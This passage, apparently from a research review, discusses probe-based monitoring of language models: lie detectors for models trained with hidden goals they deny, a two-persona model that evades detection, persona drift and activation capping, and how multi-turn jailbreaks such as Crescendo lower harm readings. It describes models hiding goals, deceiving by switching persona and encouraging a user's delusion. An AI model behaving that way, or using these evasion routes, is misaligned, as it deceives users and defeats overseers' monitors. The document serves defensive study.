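Another test used eight fine-tuned models, each with a hidden goal that it denied having. The probes' AUROCs were between 0.904 and 0.997 for five of the models. But a much simpler method did about as well. It appends a question about truthfulness and compares the model's probabilities of admitting and denying that it lied. Its median AUROC over the eight models was 0.913, compared with 0.908 for the most complex probe.

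One of the eight models has two personas. When the system prompt identifies the user as a business customer, the model steers users who ask about renting computer chips towards a fictional company called Bird Labs. When the prompt identifies the user as a free user, it behaves like the original model. In both cases, it denies having the goal of promoting Bird Labs. With the threshold set for a 2% false-positive rate, the probe flagged 94% of the denials to business customers but only 2% of those to free users.

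The researchers suggest that the free-tier persona "believes" that it has no hidden goal. That may be true in an ordinary sense, because this persona never promotes Bird Labs. This is a problem for testing a model before release, because even a perfect lie detector will find nothing wrong if the tester talks only to the free-tier persona. The detector would have to read the activations while the other persona is active.

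These results support training probes on broad data, but they don't show that a large dataset is enough by itself. The Cundy probe was trained on 129,776 responses, far more than any other earlier probe, yet it failed the compliance test almost completely. Von Klinski and colleagues fixed that failure with a small number of well-chosen contrasts. The three tests of falsehoods that the transcript doesn't reveal don't include a character who sincerely denies well-known facts, such as a flat-earther, so it's unclear how the FIBS probes would handle one.

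### Directions from honest and deceptive characters

Role-play can also supply the training data for a lie detector. Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Lies*, asked models to play deceptive characters, such as a spin doctor, and honest ones, such as a fact checker. They averaged the activations over each character's responses to get a vector *v*ₚ, then calculated

*d* = mean of *v*ₚ over deceptive characters − mean of *v*ₚ over honest characters.

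This is a difference of means in which every example is a character. It needs no labelled lies, so it can't learn the quirks of one set of lies. Mahadik and Skapars had proposed the method for smaller models earlier in 2026. Al Zami and colleagues added ten characters, including a "feigned novice" who pretends not to know an answer and an honest novice who doesn't know it.

On Liars' Bench, a collection of lies by four open models, the persona direction reached an AUROC of 0.916 in Llama 3.3 70B, while ordinary probes trained on one dataset averaged 0.732 on the other datasets. The direction also did better than such probes in Mistral and Gemma models, but worse in Qwen2.5 72B (0.453 compared with 0.559). Qwen often failed to stay in character, but a revised prompt that mostly fixed this didn't fix the direction's poor performance.

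Comparison with probes trained on a single dataset quite favours the persona direction. An ordinary probe trained on five datasets together averaged 0.850 in Llama, and it and the persona direction performed equally well once the researchers excluded a dataset in which models deny knowing the answers to hazardous questions. Without that dataset, a direction from sycophantic and blunt characters, none of them designed to be deceptive, transferred best. This makes it doubtful that the method isolates deception rather than a more general difference in manner.

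The hazardous questions are a useful test because a lie and an honest answer can have identical wording. "I do not know the answer" is a lie only if the model does know. A direction built from the ten new characters flagged 88% of the false denials, but also 95% of the honest ones. Among replies that said exactly "I do not know the answer", the full persona direction had an AUROC of 0.721. This is no better than chance, since random directions reached 0.733 at the upper end of their range, so the persona direction had mostly been detecting the words of a denial.

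The researchers therefore built another direction from the difference in average activations between 60 questions that the model could answer and 60 that nobody could answer, such as questions about unrecorded details of real places. They inserted the same denial after each question, so the difference can't come from the words of the reply.

This knowledge direction scored 0.793 in Llama and 0.840 in Mistral on identical denials, both above the range for random directions. Its score was only slightly above that range in Qwen and within it in Gemma, where the test contained only 34 lies. The lies and honest denials still answer different questions, so the direction may detect the kind of question as well as knowledge.

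These directions would miss many lies in practice, even where they rank lies well against honest answers. With a threshold that flags 1% of honest answers, the persona direction detected 47% of the lies in Llama and the knowledge direction detected 21%.

### Whether a role-played falsehood is a lie

On a common philosophical definition, someone lies by stating what they believe to be false. When a model role-plays a flat-earther and says that the Earth is flat, whether this is a lie depends on whose beliefs count. It is a lie by the model's default beliefs, but not by those of the character, who sincerely believes that the Earth is flat.

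Von Klinski and colleagues choose the default beliefs for safety reasons. They acknowledge that role-played falsehoods aren't clear cases of deception, but a user who receives false medical advice may suffer the same harm whatever the model's reason for giving it. A drawback is that a flat-earther's dialogue written at a novelist's request would also count as lies.

A better argument for using default beliefs is that a model could deceive a user by switching to a character who doesn't know the answer, a possibility Al Zami and colleagues mention. If only the character's beliefs counted, the character wouldn't be lying, and the model could avoid a lie detector just by changing roles.

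Ying and colleagues told a model to pretend to be a dishonest person making statements about the world. Because the user now expected false statements, they counted the model's true statements as lies and its false ones as honest. The default-belief definition gives the opposite labels. As in Jayabahu's game, a probe's AUROCs under the two labellings must sum to 1, so no probe can do well on both.

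Their probes for ordinary truths scored about 0.55 on this task, which would be a failure under either definition. But their probe trained on all datasets together also worked on this task, and von Klinski and colleagues succeeded with the opposite labels in the same Llama model. The model's activations therefore probably contain enough information for both definitions, and the training labels determine which one a probe learns.

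The definition in FIBS falls between these. Hollinsworth and colleagues treat a model as believing well-known facts it learned in training, so a role-played flat-earther's claim would normally count as a knowing falsehood. But for the model with two personas, they consider the possibility that one persona has a different belief about its own goals. This may be reasonable, because a model's goals, unlike the shape of the Earth, might depend on which persona is active.

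Sturgeon and colleagues conclude in their summary post that if a persona can change a model's representation of truth, a model that contradicts itself in two contexts may have adopted different beliefs without lying in either. In their experiments, prompted characters changed this representation only slightly, while it changed much more in models with emergent misalignment.

It seems best for a chatbot monitor to check separately whether a reply contradicts the model's default beliefs and whether the user understands that it is role-play. A probe might detect the contradiction, but the best evidence of the user's understanding is usually in the text of the conversation. That understanding can also change, since someone who begins by asking a character about chakras as a game may later take its advice seriously.

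## Drift away from the assistant persona in ordinary conversations

The characters in the previous experiments came from a prompt, but a model can also leave its usual persona without anyone asking it to. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) describe a direction in activation space that tracks how close a model is to its default helpful assistant persona, and they use it to follow simulated conversations turn by turn. Models mostly stayed near the assistant end in conversations about coding and writing, but moved away from it in conversations about emotional problems or the nature of AI, even though nobody attempted a jailbreak.

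### Building the axis

The researchers studied Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They listed 275 roles, from reviewer and consultant to ghost and leviathan. For each role, a model answered 240 questions under five different system prompts, for a total of 1,200 replies. A judge model checked whether each reply was in role. The researchers averaged the activations over all tokens of the replies that were, to get a vector μᵣ for each role *r*. They did the same for 1,200 replies that the model gave as itself, to get μ₀.

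The assistant axis is the difference of means

*v* = μ₀ − mean of μᵣ over all fully played roles.

The model answers the same questions in every role, so the subject matter should largely cancel out. To place a reply on the axis, the researchers average its activations over its tokens and take the dot product of this average with *v* scaled to length 1. A high value means the reply resembles the default assistant.

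The axis is also similar to the direction along which the characters vary most, which can be found with principal component analysis. That direction has evaluators and consultants at one end and bards and ghosts at the other, and its cosine with the axis was above 0.71 at the middle layer of all three models. Moving a model's activations along the axis also changes its behaviour. When Lu and colleagues pushed Qwen's activations away from the assistant end, it invented a human name and a career for itself. Stronger pushes often produced mystical, theatrical prose.

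### The simulated conversations

Three language models (Kimi K2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5) played the users. For each of four domains, the researchers wrote five user characters and gave each one 20 topics, which made 100 conversations per domain of up to 15 turns each. One therapy user, for example, is a perfectionist graduate student who writes late at night when no therapist is available. The tested model had no system prompt.

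All three models drifted from the assistant persona in therapy and philosophy conversations, whichever model played the user. Llama drifted furthest when the user asked about AI subjectivity. Gemma also drifted somewhat in writing conversations, probably because users asked it for particular creative voices.

Lu and colleagues graph the drift but don't report its size in numbers. Raw projections would be hard to interpret anyway, because their scale differs between models. A more useful unit would be the length of *v* before scaling, which is the distance along the axis from the average default reply to the average role-played one. Drift measured in this unit would show how far the model had moved towards a typical character.

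Some of the difference between domains may come from where conversations started rather than from drift. When the researchers repeated the analysis with the principal component in place of the axis, values fell over time in some therapy and philosophy conversations but were low from the start in others.

The coding conversations were also short by the standards of current coding agents. Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *ContextEcho*, stopped a real programming session of 1,242 turns at 12 points and asked an unrelated question each time, such as what the model's favourite programming language was. A judge scored how much each answer sounded like the usual assistant, from 0 to 3. In 17 of 23 models, the score was at least 0.30 points lower after the real session than after meaningless filler of the same length. The drop was often present at the first point measured and did not grow steadily.

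Ding and colleagues studied the models' answers, not their activations, and a model can name Python as its favourite language without having moved far along the assistant axis. Still, their results make it doubtful that stability over 15 turns of coding help is much evidence of stability over a session lasting hours.

### The latest message and the earlier ones

Lu and colleagues used linear regression to predict a reply's position on the axis from the embedding of the user message before it, a vector that summarises the message's meaning. They used about 15,000 messages per model. Requests for checklists, technical explanations and edits kept the model near the assistant end. Replies were furthest from that end after users disclosed emotional vulnerability, asked for a particular authorial voice, or pressed the model to stop hedging and describe its experience.

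The embeddings explained 53% to 77% of the variance in the reply's position but only 10% of the variance in its change from the previous reply. Lu and colleagues conclude that the position depends mostly on the latest message. A simple model shows how both figures could arise. Suppose the position at turn *t* is *f*(*m*ₜ) + *e*ₜ, where *m*ₜ is the latest message and *e*ₜ is noise. The change from the previous turn is then

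*f*(*m*ₜ) − *f*(*m*ₜ₋₁) + *e*ₜ − *e*ₜ₋₁.

If a user sends two similar messages in a row, the first two terms nearly cancel, leaving mostly noise. The latest message can therefore determine the position but still predict the change poorly.

But the regression can't rule out an effect of the earlier conversation, because users write each message in response to what came before. It also seems to pool the four domains, so an embedding that only distinguished therapy from coding would predict the position fairly well.

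One case study shows how quickly a model can return to the assistant persona. The user first tells Qwen to play a broker of insider information, and Qwen's position drops out of the assistant's range. After several ordinary requests for explanations, its position is back in that range, and Qwen refuses the next harmful request in half of the repeated runs.

In *Where is the Mind?*, Beckmann and Butlin (2026) report a small experiment that gives more direct evidence that earlier replies matter. They took a conversation in which Qwen had come to speak as a conscious being and edited the stored results that attention reads from earlier tokens. The edit shifted only the results for the model's own past replies towards the assistant end and left the text unchanged. Asked ten times who it was, the model always called itself a "ghost in the machine" without the edit and always called itself a language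 model with it. Beckmann and Butlin call this result preliminary. If it holds up, the model reconstructs its persona partly from its own earlier activations, not just from the latest message.

### When models talk to each other

The users in Lu and colleagues' conversations were language models, so some of the drift could have come from the way two models interact. In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) studied such interactions in 20-turn debates on 20 controversial topics, either between two copies of one model or between two different models.

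An attractor here is a style of conversation that a model tends to settle into regardless of the topic. In the best-known example, Anthropic reported in 2025 that conversations between copies of Claude Opus 4 usually went from philosophy to mutual gratitude and then to exchanges of symbols. Ko and Geiping looked for less extreme cases. They embedded each reply, subtracted the average for its topic, and compared where the debates ended.

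Their main score for how distinct a model's endpoints are is less informative than it seems. It divides the mean squared distance between the endpoints of model *A* and those of its nearest neighbour *B* by the spread *W* of *A*'s own endpoints around their average μ. This works out as

*S* = 1 + *W*_B/*W*_A + ‖μ_A − μ_B‖²/*W*_A.

Ko and Geiping treat values of *S* above 1 as a sign of separation, but *S* is always above 1. Two models with the same average endpoint and the same spread would score 2, and half of the eight reported scores are between 1.50 and 1.84. Two other results are better evidence for attractors. Repeated runs of selected debates ended in similar regions, and the models still separated when neither speaker had a side to defend.

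With two different models, Ko and Geiping measured how far each one moved towards its partner's usual endpoint. If *s*_A and *s*_B are the endpoints of the two models when each debates itself, and *m*_A is where *A* ends up when it debates *B*, the pull on *A* is

α = (*m*_A − *s*_A) · (*s*_B − *s*_A) / ‖*s*_B − *s*_A‖².

A value of 0 means the model did not move towards its partner, and 1 means it moved all the way. The average was lowest for Claude Haiku (0.266) and highest for GPT-4.1 nano (0.665). These values are probably somewhat too high, because any chance variation in *s*_A enters both factors of the numerator and counts as pull. The models also moved a long way in directions other than towards the partner, so the result wasn't a simple average of the two styles.

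Claude Haiku often commented on the conversation itself, and its partners began to do so more. A partner with this habit might push a model away from its assistant persona, since pressing a model to reflect on itself was among the strongest triggers of drift in Lu and colleagues' study. Ko and Geiping can't test this because they analysed the text of the replies, not the models' activations. Lu and colleagues found the same broad pattern with three different simulated users, so one partner's habits are unlikely to have caused it. They did not repeat the experiment with people.

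### Position on the axis and harmful replies

To test whether a model far from its assistant persona is more dangerous, Lu and colleagues combined the 275 roles with 10 harmless questions to make 2,750 opening turns. They followed each one with 440 different harmful requests, such as a question about running a ransomware attack. The second reply was harmful more often when the first reply was further from the assistant persona, with a correlation of 0.39 to 0.52 in absolute value. The first reply's position therefore accounts for about 15% to 27% of the variance in the rate of harmful second replies.

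When the first reply was near the assistant end of the axis, harmful replies were very rare. When it was far from that end, their frequency depended on the character the model was playing. An angel and a demon are about equally far from the assistant, but the demon complied with harmful requests more often. The axis measures how far a model has moved from its default persona, but not which character it has moved towards.

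These characters came from system prompts, so the correlation doesn't directly measure the danger of gradual drift. The only evidence on that danger comes from a few case studies. In one, a simulated user becomes convinced that Qwen is waking up. Qwen's replies are hedged at first, but it later responds to the user, whose family is worried, with "You're touching the edges of something real". The researchers designed these conversations to elicit this behaviour, so the case studies don't show how common it is.

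### Activation capping

Lu and colleagues also used the axis to prevent drift. Their method, activation capping, keeps the projection above a floor τ by changing each activation *h* at the chosen layers to

*h* − *v* · min(*h·v* − τ, 0),

where *v* has length 1. If the floor is 5 and the projection is 8, the minimum is 0 and nothing changes. If the projection is 3, the minimum is −2, so the method adds 2*v* and raises the projection to exactly 5.

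The floor was the 25th percentile of projections in the role-play data, roughly where the average default reply lay. Many ordinary activations are therefore likely to fall below it, and the method will change them slightly too. The best results came from capping 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80, from the middle of the network onwards.

On 1,100 jailbreak prompts that assign a harmful persona, capping reduced harmful replies by nearly 60% (Anthropic's summary gives roughly 50%). Without capping, the jailbreaks worked 65% to 89% of the time, depending on the model, so a 60% reduction would leave a success rate of about 26% to 35%. Performance did not fall overall on tests of instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. The researchers chose the layers and floor using these same tests, so the figures may be somewhat optimistic.

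Capping also changed the responses in the case studies. When the researchers replayed the conversation about AI consciousness with capping and the same user messages, Qwen no longer encouraged the delusion.

### Using the axis alongside a truth or harm probe

Developers could track a model's position on the axis to detect when it has left the persona they trained a probe on, and then trust the probe's readings less. None of these studies measured both this position and a truth probe's readings in the same conversation, so how well this would work is unknown.

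It would probably produce many false alarms, because a model can leave its assistant persona without making a truth probe fail, as von Klinski and colleagues showed with prompted characters in the same Llama model. It could also miss failures. A model that plays opposite day, or follows a rule to lie to rivals, may still be close to its default persona while a poorly trained probe's readings reverse. In the argument about consciousness in Gemma 3, both sides might be equally far from the assistant persona even though the factuality readings change from one side to the other.

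Harmful replies rarely followed positions near the assistant end, so for a harm probe, a position near that end is stronger evidence of safety than a position far from it is of harm. But this result comes from one type of two-turn conversation, and an attacker might get harmful help from a model that never leaves its assistant persona.

The axis is also a fixed direction that Lu and colleagues built from answers to single questions, so its readings may change meaning in a long conversation. For example, a therapy reply could score low because it is warm and personal, even if the model is still playing the assistant.

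Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026), in *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, found that the axis depends on the language. They rebuilt it for Qwen in 31 languages. Its cosine with the English axis ranged from 0.378 for Swahili to 0.911 for Spanish, whereas two separate English versions had a cosine of 0.969 with each other. In all 30 languages other than English, the model's default state lay below the floor for English. A monitor with an English threshold could therefore report drift after a user switched languages, even if the model was behaving normally for the new language.

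The differences in direction may matter less than one would expect from the cosines. When Yoo and colleagues pushed the model away from the assistant persona, it gave harmful help only 2.1 percentage points more often with a language's own axis than with the English one.

The reading also depends on whose words the model is processing. In the conversation about consciousness, Beckmann and Butlin capped only Qwen's replies. The readings on those replies stayed near the assistant end of the axis, but the readings on the user's messages were almost the same as without capping. Beckmann and Butlin suggest that the axis describes the user when the model is processing the user's messages, so a monitor should average over the model's replies alone.

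Beckmann and Butlin's edit of the stored activations is the best evidence that the axis keeps its meaning late in a conversation, because it changed how the model described itself after the model had already drifted. The capping case studies are less informative because capping was active from the first token, so the model never drifted. A more thorough test would rebuild the axis at several points in the same conversations by having the model answer a set of questions at each point, both as itself and as various characters. Adding questions with known answers would show whether a truth probe becomes less accurate as the model moves along the axis, or only as the conversation gets longer.

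## Harmfulness and refusal during multi-turn attacks

In a multi-turn attack, a user spreads a harmful goal over several messages that look harmless on their own. This often works on models that resist the same goal in a single message, as *Investigating and Alleviating Harm Amplification in LLM Interactions* (2026) found with three assistants. When the model answers, a probe could still detect the attack, but only if the model's activations represent the harm.

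The evidence seems mixed. Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues (2025), in *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks*, found that a probe classified a Llama model's harmful replies as increasingly benign when the context included more of the earlier conversation. In an experiment from September 2026, harmful conversations became easier to separate from harmless ones as they went on. The two studies trained their probes on different data and applied them to different tokens, so both results could be right.

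### Harmfulness and refusal in single prompts

Earlier work often treated harmfulness and refusal as one concept. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) showed that adding one direction to a model's activations makes it refuse harmless instructions. That direction is the difference between the model's mean activations on harmful and harmless prompts. Chat models refuse most harmful prompts and answer most harmless ones, so the direction could represent harmfulness, refusal or a mixture of the two. The true bit and the expected answer overlap in a similar way in Jayabahu's ally trials.

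Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, separated harmfulness from refusal by collecting harmful instructions that a model accepted and harmless ones that it refused. They checked whether the activations for these exceptions were closer to those for refused harmful instructions or to those for accepted harmless ones. At the last token of the user's instruction, the exceptions grouped by whether they were harmful, but at the last token of the whole prompt, which belongs to the chat template, they grouped by whether the model refused them. The researchers had looked at the template because removing the template tokens after the instruction made models refuse far fewer harmful instructions.

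The grouping at the end of the prompt has another possible explanation. The model may have misjudged the exceptions, in which case the activations there could still represent harmfulness, only wrongly. Zhao and colleagues therefore tested the two directions by steering. Adding either one made models refuse harmless instructions, so refusals alone couldn't distinguish them. The researchers then appended a question asking whether the request could cause harm, which the model had to answer with "Certainly" or "No". These are the typical results that Zhao and colleagues give:

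| Request | No steering | Harmfulness direction | Refusal direction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Harmless | "No" | "Certainly" (direction added) | "No" (direction added) |
| Harmful | "Certainly" | "No" (direction subtracted) | "No" (direction added) |

The harmfulness direction changes the model's answer about harm in the expected way for both kinds of request. The refusal direction is harder to interpret. Adding it probably just makes words like "No" more likely, although the bottom right cell, taken literally, would mean that it convinces the model that a harmful request is harmless.

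A reader made a similar point in a comment on the summary post for *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, arguing that a true refusal would mean declining to answer, whereas "No" is an answer. The researchers replied that the refusal direction may work more shallowly, by eliciting refusal words. This doesn't affect the evidence for a separate harmfulness direction, but it weakens the claim that refusal steering doesn't change the model's judgement, because a push towards "No" would hide any change in how the model judges a harmless request.

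The cosine between the harmfulness and refusal directions was only about 0.1 in Llama 2. Zhao and colleagues took the two directions from different tokens, so some of the difference could come from token position. Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *HARC* by calculating both directions from the same tokens, the first 32 of the model's reply. These directions were also nearly perpendicular in a late layer of Llama-3.1-8B, but they were much more similar in the middle of the network, around layer 12. A probe at that depth might not distinguish harmfulness from refusal at all.

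*Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) describes a similar separation in a multilingual model, where the change in activations that accompanied refusal had a cosine of at most 0.10 with the harm direction at every layer. But the harm signal in that model was weak. Even at the best layer, the average scores for harmful and harmless prompts were only 0.95 standard deviations apart, equivalent to an AUROC of about 0.75 if the scores are normally distributed.

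The separation matters for monitoring because some jailbreaks lower the refusal reading but leave the harmfulness reading high. Zhao and colleagues used this to build a detector, Latent Guard, which classifies an instruction by the cluster its activations are closest to. In Qwen2, Latent Guard was 75% accurate on jailbreaks that use persuasion, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate model fine-tuned to detect unsafe text. It kept working after the researchers fine-tuned the underlying models to accept harmful instructions.

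A probe that reads only the end of a prompt can miss a harmful request even without a long conversation. In *Before the Last Token*, Doda (2026) trained probes at the last prompt token of three models, using plain harmful and harmless prompts. The probes detected about 95% of new harmful requests but only 64% to 87% of the same requests inside jailbreak templates. In all 279 missed prompts where Doda located the original request, the same probe detected harm on at least one token of that request.

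This is weak evidence that the probe detected the harm earlier in the prompt, because at least one token also set it off in every prompt of a harmless test set. Doda found stronger evidence by modelling how activations change over the user's text and comparing each prompt with typical harmful and harmless sequences. This method caught 652 of the 696 missed jailbreaks and flagged 6% to 15% of the harmless prompts, fewer than the original probes did. So the token position at which activations are read can change the result substantially, even when the model and the request stay the same.

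### Replies that look more benign with more history

Bullwinkel and colleagues studied Crescendo, an attack that escalates gradually and refers back to the model's own replies. They tested it on Llama-3-8B with and without circuit breakers. To add this defence, developers fine-tune a model so that its activations on harmful text become perpendicular to the original ones, which disrupts the output. The defence had reduced the success rate of various single-message attacks to 3.8% on average, but automated Crescendo attacks still succeeded 54.2% of the time, compared with 64.2% for the original model.

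For a closer look, the researchers carried out five successful attacks by hand. Let the messages and replies of such a conversation be *p*₁, *r*₁, …, *p*ₙ, *r*ₙ, where *r*ₙ is the final, harmful reply. They gave the model only the last *k* pairs and recorded the activations at every token of *r*ₙ. A small neural network, trained on single-turn exchanges, then classified each token as harmful or benign. The measure is

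*H*(*k*) = (number of tokens in *r*ₙ classified as harmful) / (number of tokens in *r*ₙ).

The words of the reply are identical for every *k*, so any change in *H* must come from the text before it.

In both models, *H* tended to fall as *k* increased. The sharpest drop was usually between one turn and two, except in one of the five attacks. With the full conversation included, the activations lay closer to those of benign replies than to those of harmful ones. Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest that each message lacks openly harmful context, so the model's activations stay in a benign region and it keeps complying. By the end, the model has everything it needs to write the harmful reply but still represents that reply as benign.

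They also changed the history in three other ways:

- Pasting the whole conversation into one user message gave almost the same *H*. The markers that show which turns belong to the assistant therefore made little difference, unlike in the argument about consciousness in Gemma 3, where the factuality reading switched with the speaker.
- Blocking attention from the final reply to the model's earlier replies raised *H* in some attacks but had a much smaller effect in others. Some information from the blocked replies could still have reached the final one through the user messages that came after them.
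- Replacing the history with a direct request for the harmful content consistently raised *H* by a large amount.

The direct request is the most informative of these controls because it shows that the probe can classify these replies as harmful, at least when the request before them is explicit. But a reply to an openly harmful request also resembles the probe's training examples much more closely, so the difference in *H* could reflect how familiar the format is as well as how harmful the exchange appears.

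The probes were 99.7% and 99.9% accurate on held-out single-turn data. The researchers describe splitting the data by token, so tokens from the same reply could appear in both the training and test sets. Accuracy on entirely new replies may be lower, though this wouldn't explain why *H* depends on the history.

A bigger problem is that the study has no harmless conversations of the same length for comparison. *H* depends on a threshold, so an offset shift in long conversations could lower it by itself. Bullwinkel and colleagues warn that their probe may have picked up some other difference between its training examples and the attacks. The result at *k* = 1 is also hard to interpret, because a message that refers to earlier turns makes less sense without them. Some of the drop from one turn to two may occur because the added turn makes the exchange easier to understand.

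All five attacks succeeded, so the study can't show whether a lower *H* makes success more likely. That would require comparing them with failed attacks on the same goals.

### Harmfulness becoming easier to read

The September 2026 experiment included harmless goals throughout. It used Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, and the published attack frameworks Crescendo, ActorAttack and X-Teaming. An attacking language model made 20 attempts of up to ten turns each at every goal.

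The training goals came in 100 pairs, each with one harmful and one harmless goal on the same topic. Taking the difference within each pair should cancel out the topic, so that the resulting direction doesn't just detect chemistry, for example. The researchers took the test goals from another collection and chose ones unlike the training goals.

They calculated two directions. The harmfulness direction separates harmful goals from harmless ones at the last token of the attacker's message. The success direction separates attacks that ended in a harmful reply from those that did not, at the token that closes the message. An attack counted as successful if a judge model scored the final reply at least 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1.

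Harmful and harmless conversations became easier to separate in middle to late layers as the conversation progressed. They were also easier to separate when the model was given the full conversation rather than just the current message. The pattern held in all three models, although only Llama and Qwen had a system prompt telling them to avoid harmful content, so the safety instruction is unlikely to be the cause.

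It's less clear at which token the increase occurs. The main description of the results places it at the closing token, while the definitions place the harmfulness direction at the last token of the message. These tokens are adjacent, but Zhao and colleagues found that activations at the instruction and in the template can group prompts by different concepts. The closing token also isn't the last token of the prompt, where they found refusal, because the tokens that open the assistant's turn come after it.

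The harmfulness direction had a low cosine similarity with the success direction. The researchers take this to mean that the separation found in single prompts persists through a conversation, and that the attacks don't work by hiding harmfulness from the model. The second claim has good support, because hiding harmfulness should have made it harder to separate as the attacks progressed, and this didn't happen.

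The low cosine is weaker evidence about refusal. Every turn of a successful attack is labeled "successful", even if the model was about to refuse at that turn and only gave in later. Success also depends on what the attacker writes next, which can't be fully predicted from the current activation. Both problems would add noise to the success direction and lower its cosine with any other direction. The success direction did predict outcomes less reliably than the harmfulness direction predicted harmful goals. Crescendo adds another complication because it deletes refused turns from the context, so the model continues from a history that shows no refusals.

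### Different attacks, different directions

The harmfulness directions from the three frameworks had low cosine similarity with one another, yet a direction from one framework still worked moderately well on the others. Transfer was weakest for X-Teaming. Ying and colleagues found that plain cosine similarity poorly predicts how well a probe transfers, so low similarity doesn't rule out moderate transfer.

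The differences may arise partly because harmfulness has more than one direction. *Death by a Thousand Directions* (2025) built separate probes for 55 kinds of harm and found that the probes' directions lie in a space with relatively few dimensions. Zhao and colleagues also found that harmfulness directions vary more between categories of risk than refusal directions do. If different attacks bring out different aspects of harm, their average directions will differ too.

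But all three frameworks in the September 2026 experiment pursued the same goals, so the categories of harm can't be the whole explanation. The frameworks differ in style and in when the harmful goal becomes visible, with ActorAttack hiding it until late in the conversation. A direction learned at a given turn may therefore correspond to openly harmful content in one framework and only to a suspicious choice of subject in another. Kulkarni (2026), in *Latent Adversarial Detection*, also found that activations move in different directions in different attacks.

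Directions from single prompts were also often poorly aligned with directions from the conversations. A harm probe trained on single requests may therefore separate harmful from harmless content poorly in conversations, even if the activations contain plenty of information about harm.

### How both findings could be true

A simplified example with two coordinates shows how a fixed probe can classify harmful turns as benign even though harmfulness remains easy to decode. The probe's score is the first coordinate, and it classifies any turn scoring above 0 as harmful.

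| Setting | Harmful item | Harmless item | Gap on the fixed probe | Distance between the items |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Single prompts | (2, 0) | (−2, 0) | 4 | 4 |
| Late turns | (−1, 2) | (−1.5, −2) | 0.5 | 4.03 |

The fixed probe classifies both late items as harmless. If the scores have a standard deviation of 2, its AUROC falls from 0.92 to 0.57. A probe refitted on late turns still has an AUROC of 0.92, but its direction, (0.5, 4), is almost perpendicular to the original. To a researcher who measured only the fixed probe, the harm signal would seem to have disappeared.

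This fits the two studies fairly well. Bullwinkel and colleagues kept a single-turn probe fixed, while the September 2026 experiment also learned directions from the conversations. However, a simple offset shift would produce the same fall in *H*, and without harmless conversations for comparison, we can't distinguish it from a change of direction in Bullwinkel and colleagues' data.

The difference could also be due to where in the conversation the activations were read. A model might represent the attacker's message as harmful and its own reply as benign. Activations in the reply may reflect an ordinary helpful exchange, whatever the user wants to achieve. This could explain why the model doesn't refuse, but other evidence suggests that models don't always represent their replies as benign.

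Chua and colleagues compared three single-message jailbreaks in Llama-3.1-8B. One uses a persona, one rewrites the request, and one disguises it as code. At the prompt, the persona attack left the harmfulness reading high and lowered the refusal reading. The rewritten request did the reverse, and the code disguise lowered both. (The rewritten requests succeeded even with a raised refusal reading, so activity along that direction doesn't guarantee that the model will refuse.)

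While the model was writing its reply, the harmfulness reading became high for the persona and rewriting attacks. For the code attack, it was moderate but still distinguishable from the reading for a benign reply. In these attacks, harm concealed in the prompt could therefore be detected during the reply. One would expect the opposite if reading the reply explained Bullwinkel and colleagues' result.

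Chua and colleagues measured each attack at the token where its reading peaked, which may make the recovery look stronger than it would across the whole reply. They also studied single messages, and a long, friendly history could affect a reply in ways that a disguised request does not. Still, their results make it hard to attribute the conflict to the reply side alone.

The difference between fixed and newly learned directions seems like the better explanation, mostly because the September 2026 experiment found that single-prompt directions often fit conversations poorly. Researchers could easily test this more directly by applying a fixed probe and a refitted probe to the same harmful and harmless conversations, at each position in both the user's messages and the model's replies. Comparing both AUROC and the share of tokens above a threshold would also reveal any offset shift.

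### Whether late messages are simply more explicit

Harmfulness might become easier to read from the model's internal representations only because the attacker's messages become more openly harmful. Crescendo is designed to move from innocuous messages towards the goal, and ActorAttack introduces the harmful content only late. A classifier given only the text would also classify the last messages more easily than the first ones. The rising separability would then reflect the changing messages, and would show little about how the model's representation of the same content changes.

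If only the latest message determined the reading, removing the earlier ones should have made little difference, so the benefit of the full history is some evidence against that version of this explanation. But the earlier messages also contain more clues about the goal, so a text classifier would probably do better with the full conversation too. In *PsychoPass*, Ozmen and Majumdar (2026) predicted multi-turn attacks early from the path that a conversation takes through a space of text embeddings, without using the target model's activations.

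*Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) provides good evidence that its harm probe for Qwen2.5-1.5B doesn't respond only to alarming words. Harmful prompts scored 0.98 on the probe even after their trigger words were removed. Harmless prompts with alarming words scored only 0.23, although the model refused 59% of them. The probe could still be responding to how explicit a request is, because a request can state a harmful purpose clearly without using any of the removed words.

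The test goals in the September 2026 experiment may add to the problem. The training pairs are matched by topic, but the harmless test goals include removing rust from a bicycle and cooking a turkey, which are easy to tell apart from weapons or fraud. The subject should also become clearer as a conversation gets closer to its goal. Topic-matched training should stop the probe from relying on any one subject, but the direction may still contain some information about the subject.

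Explicitness can't explain Bullwinkel and colleagues' result, because the harm reading fell even though they kept the reply's wording the same. The difference between messages and replies offers another way to reconcile the two findings. The attacker's messages become more explicit and so easier to identify as harmful, while the added history makes the fixed reply look more like part of a harmless exchange. Both trends could occur in the same conversation without any change in how the model represents harmfulness in general.

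A good test would put the same ambiguous message at the end of a harmful conversation and a harmless one. Any difference in the probe's readings would have to come from the earlier turns. To check whether activations contain more than the text reveals, researchers could compare the probe with a strong text classifier given the same conversations. If the classifier did equally well, the probe might still be useful as a monitor that needs little compute, but it would be weak evidence of an internal assessment of harm that the text doesn't reveal.

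### From correlation to defence

The multi-turn results on harmfulness are correlational. Bullwinkel and colleagues changed the text before a reply and showed that history affects the activations, but they did not change the activations themselves to see whether the model would then refuse. The September 2026 experiment did not change the activations either. Zhao and colleagues did so in their steering experiments, but only on single prompts.

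Chua and colleagues come closest to testing whether the gap between recognising harm and refusing can be closed. Their method, HARC, fine-tunes a model so that harmful inputs activate the harmfulness and refusal directions together, both at the prompt and in the reply. For each of the two readings, the loss on a harmful input is

max(0, *m* − cos(*h*, *v*)),

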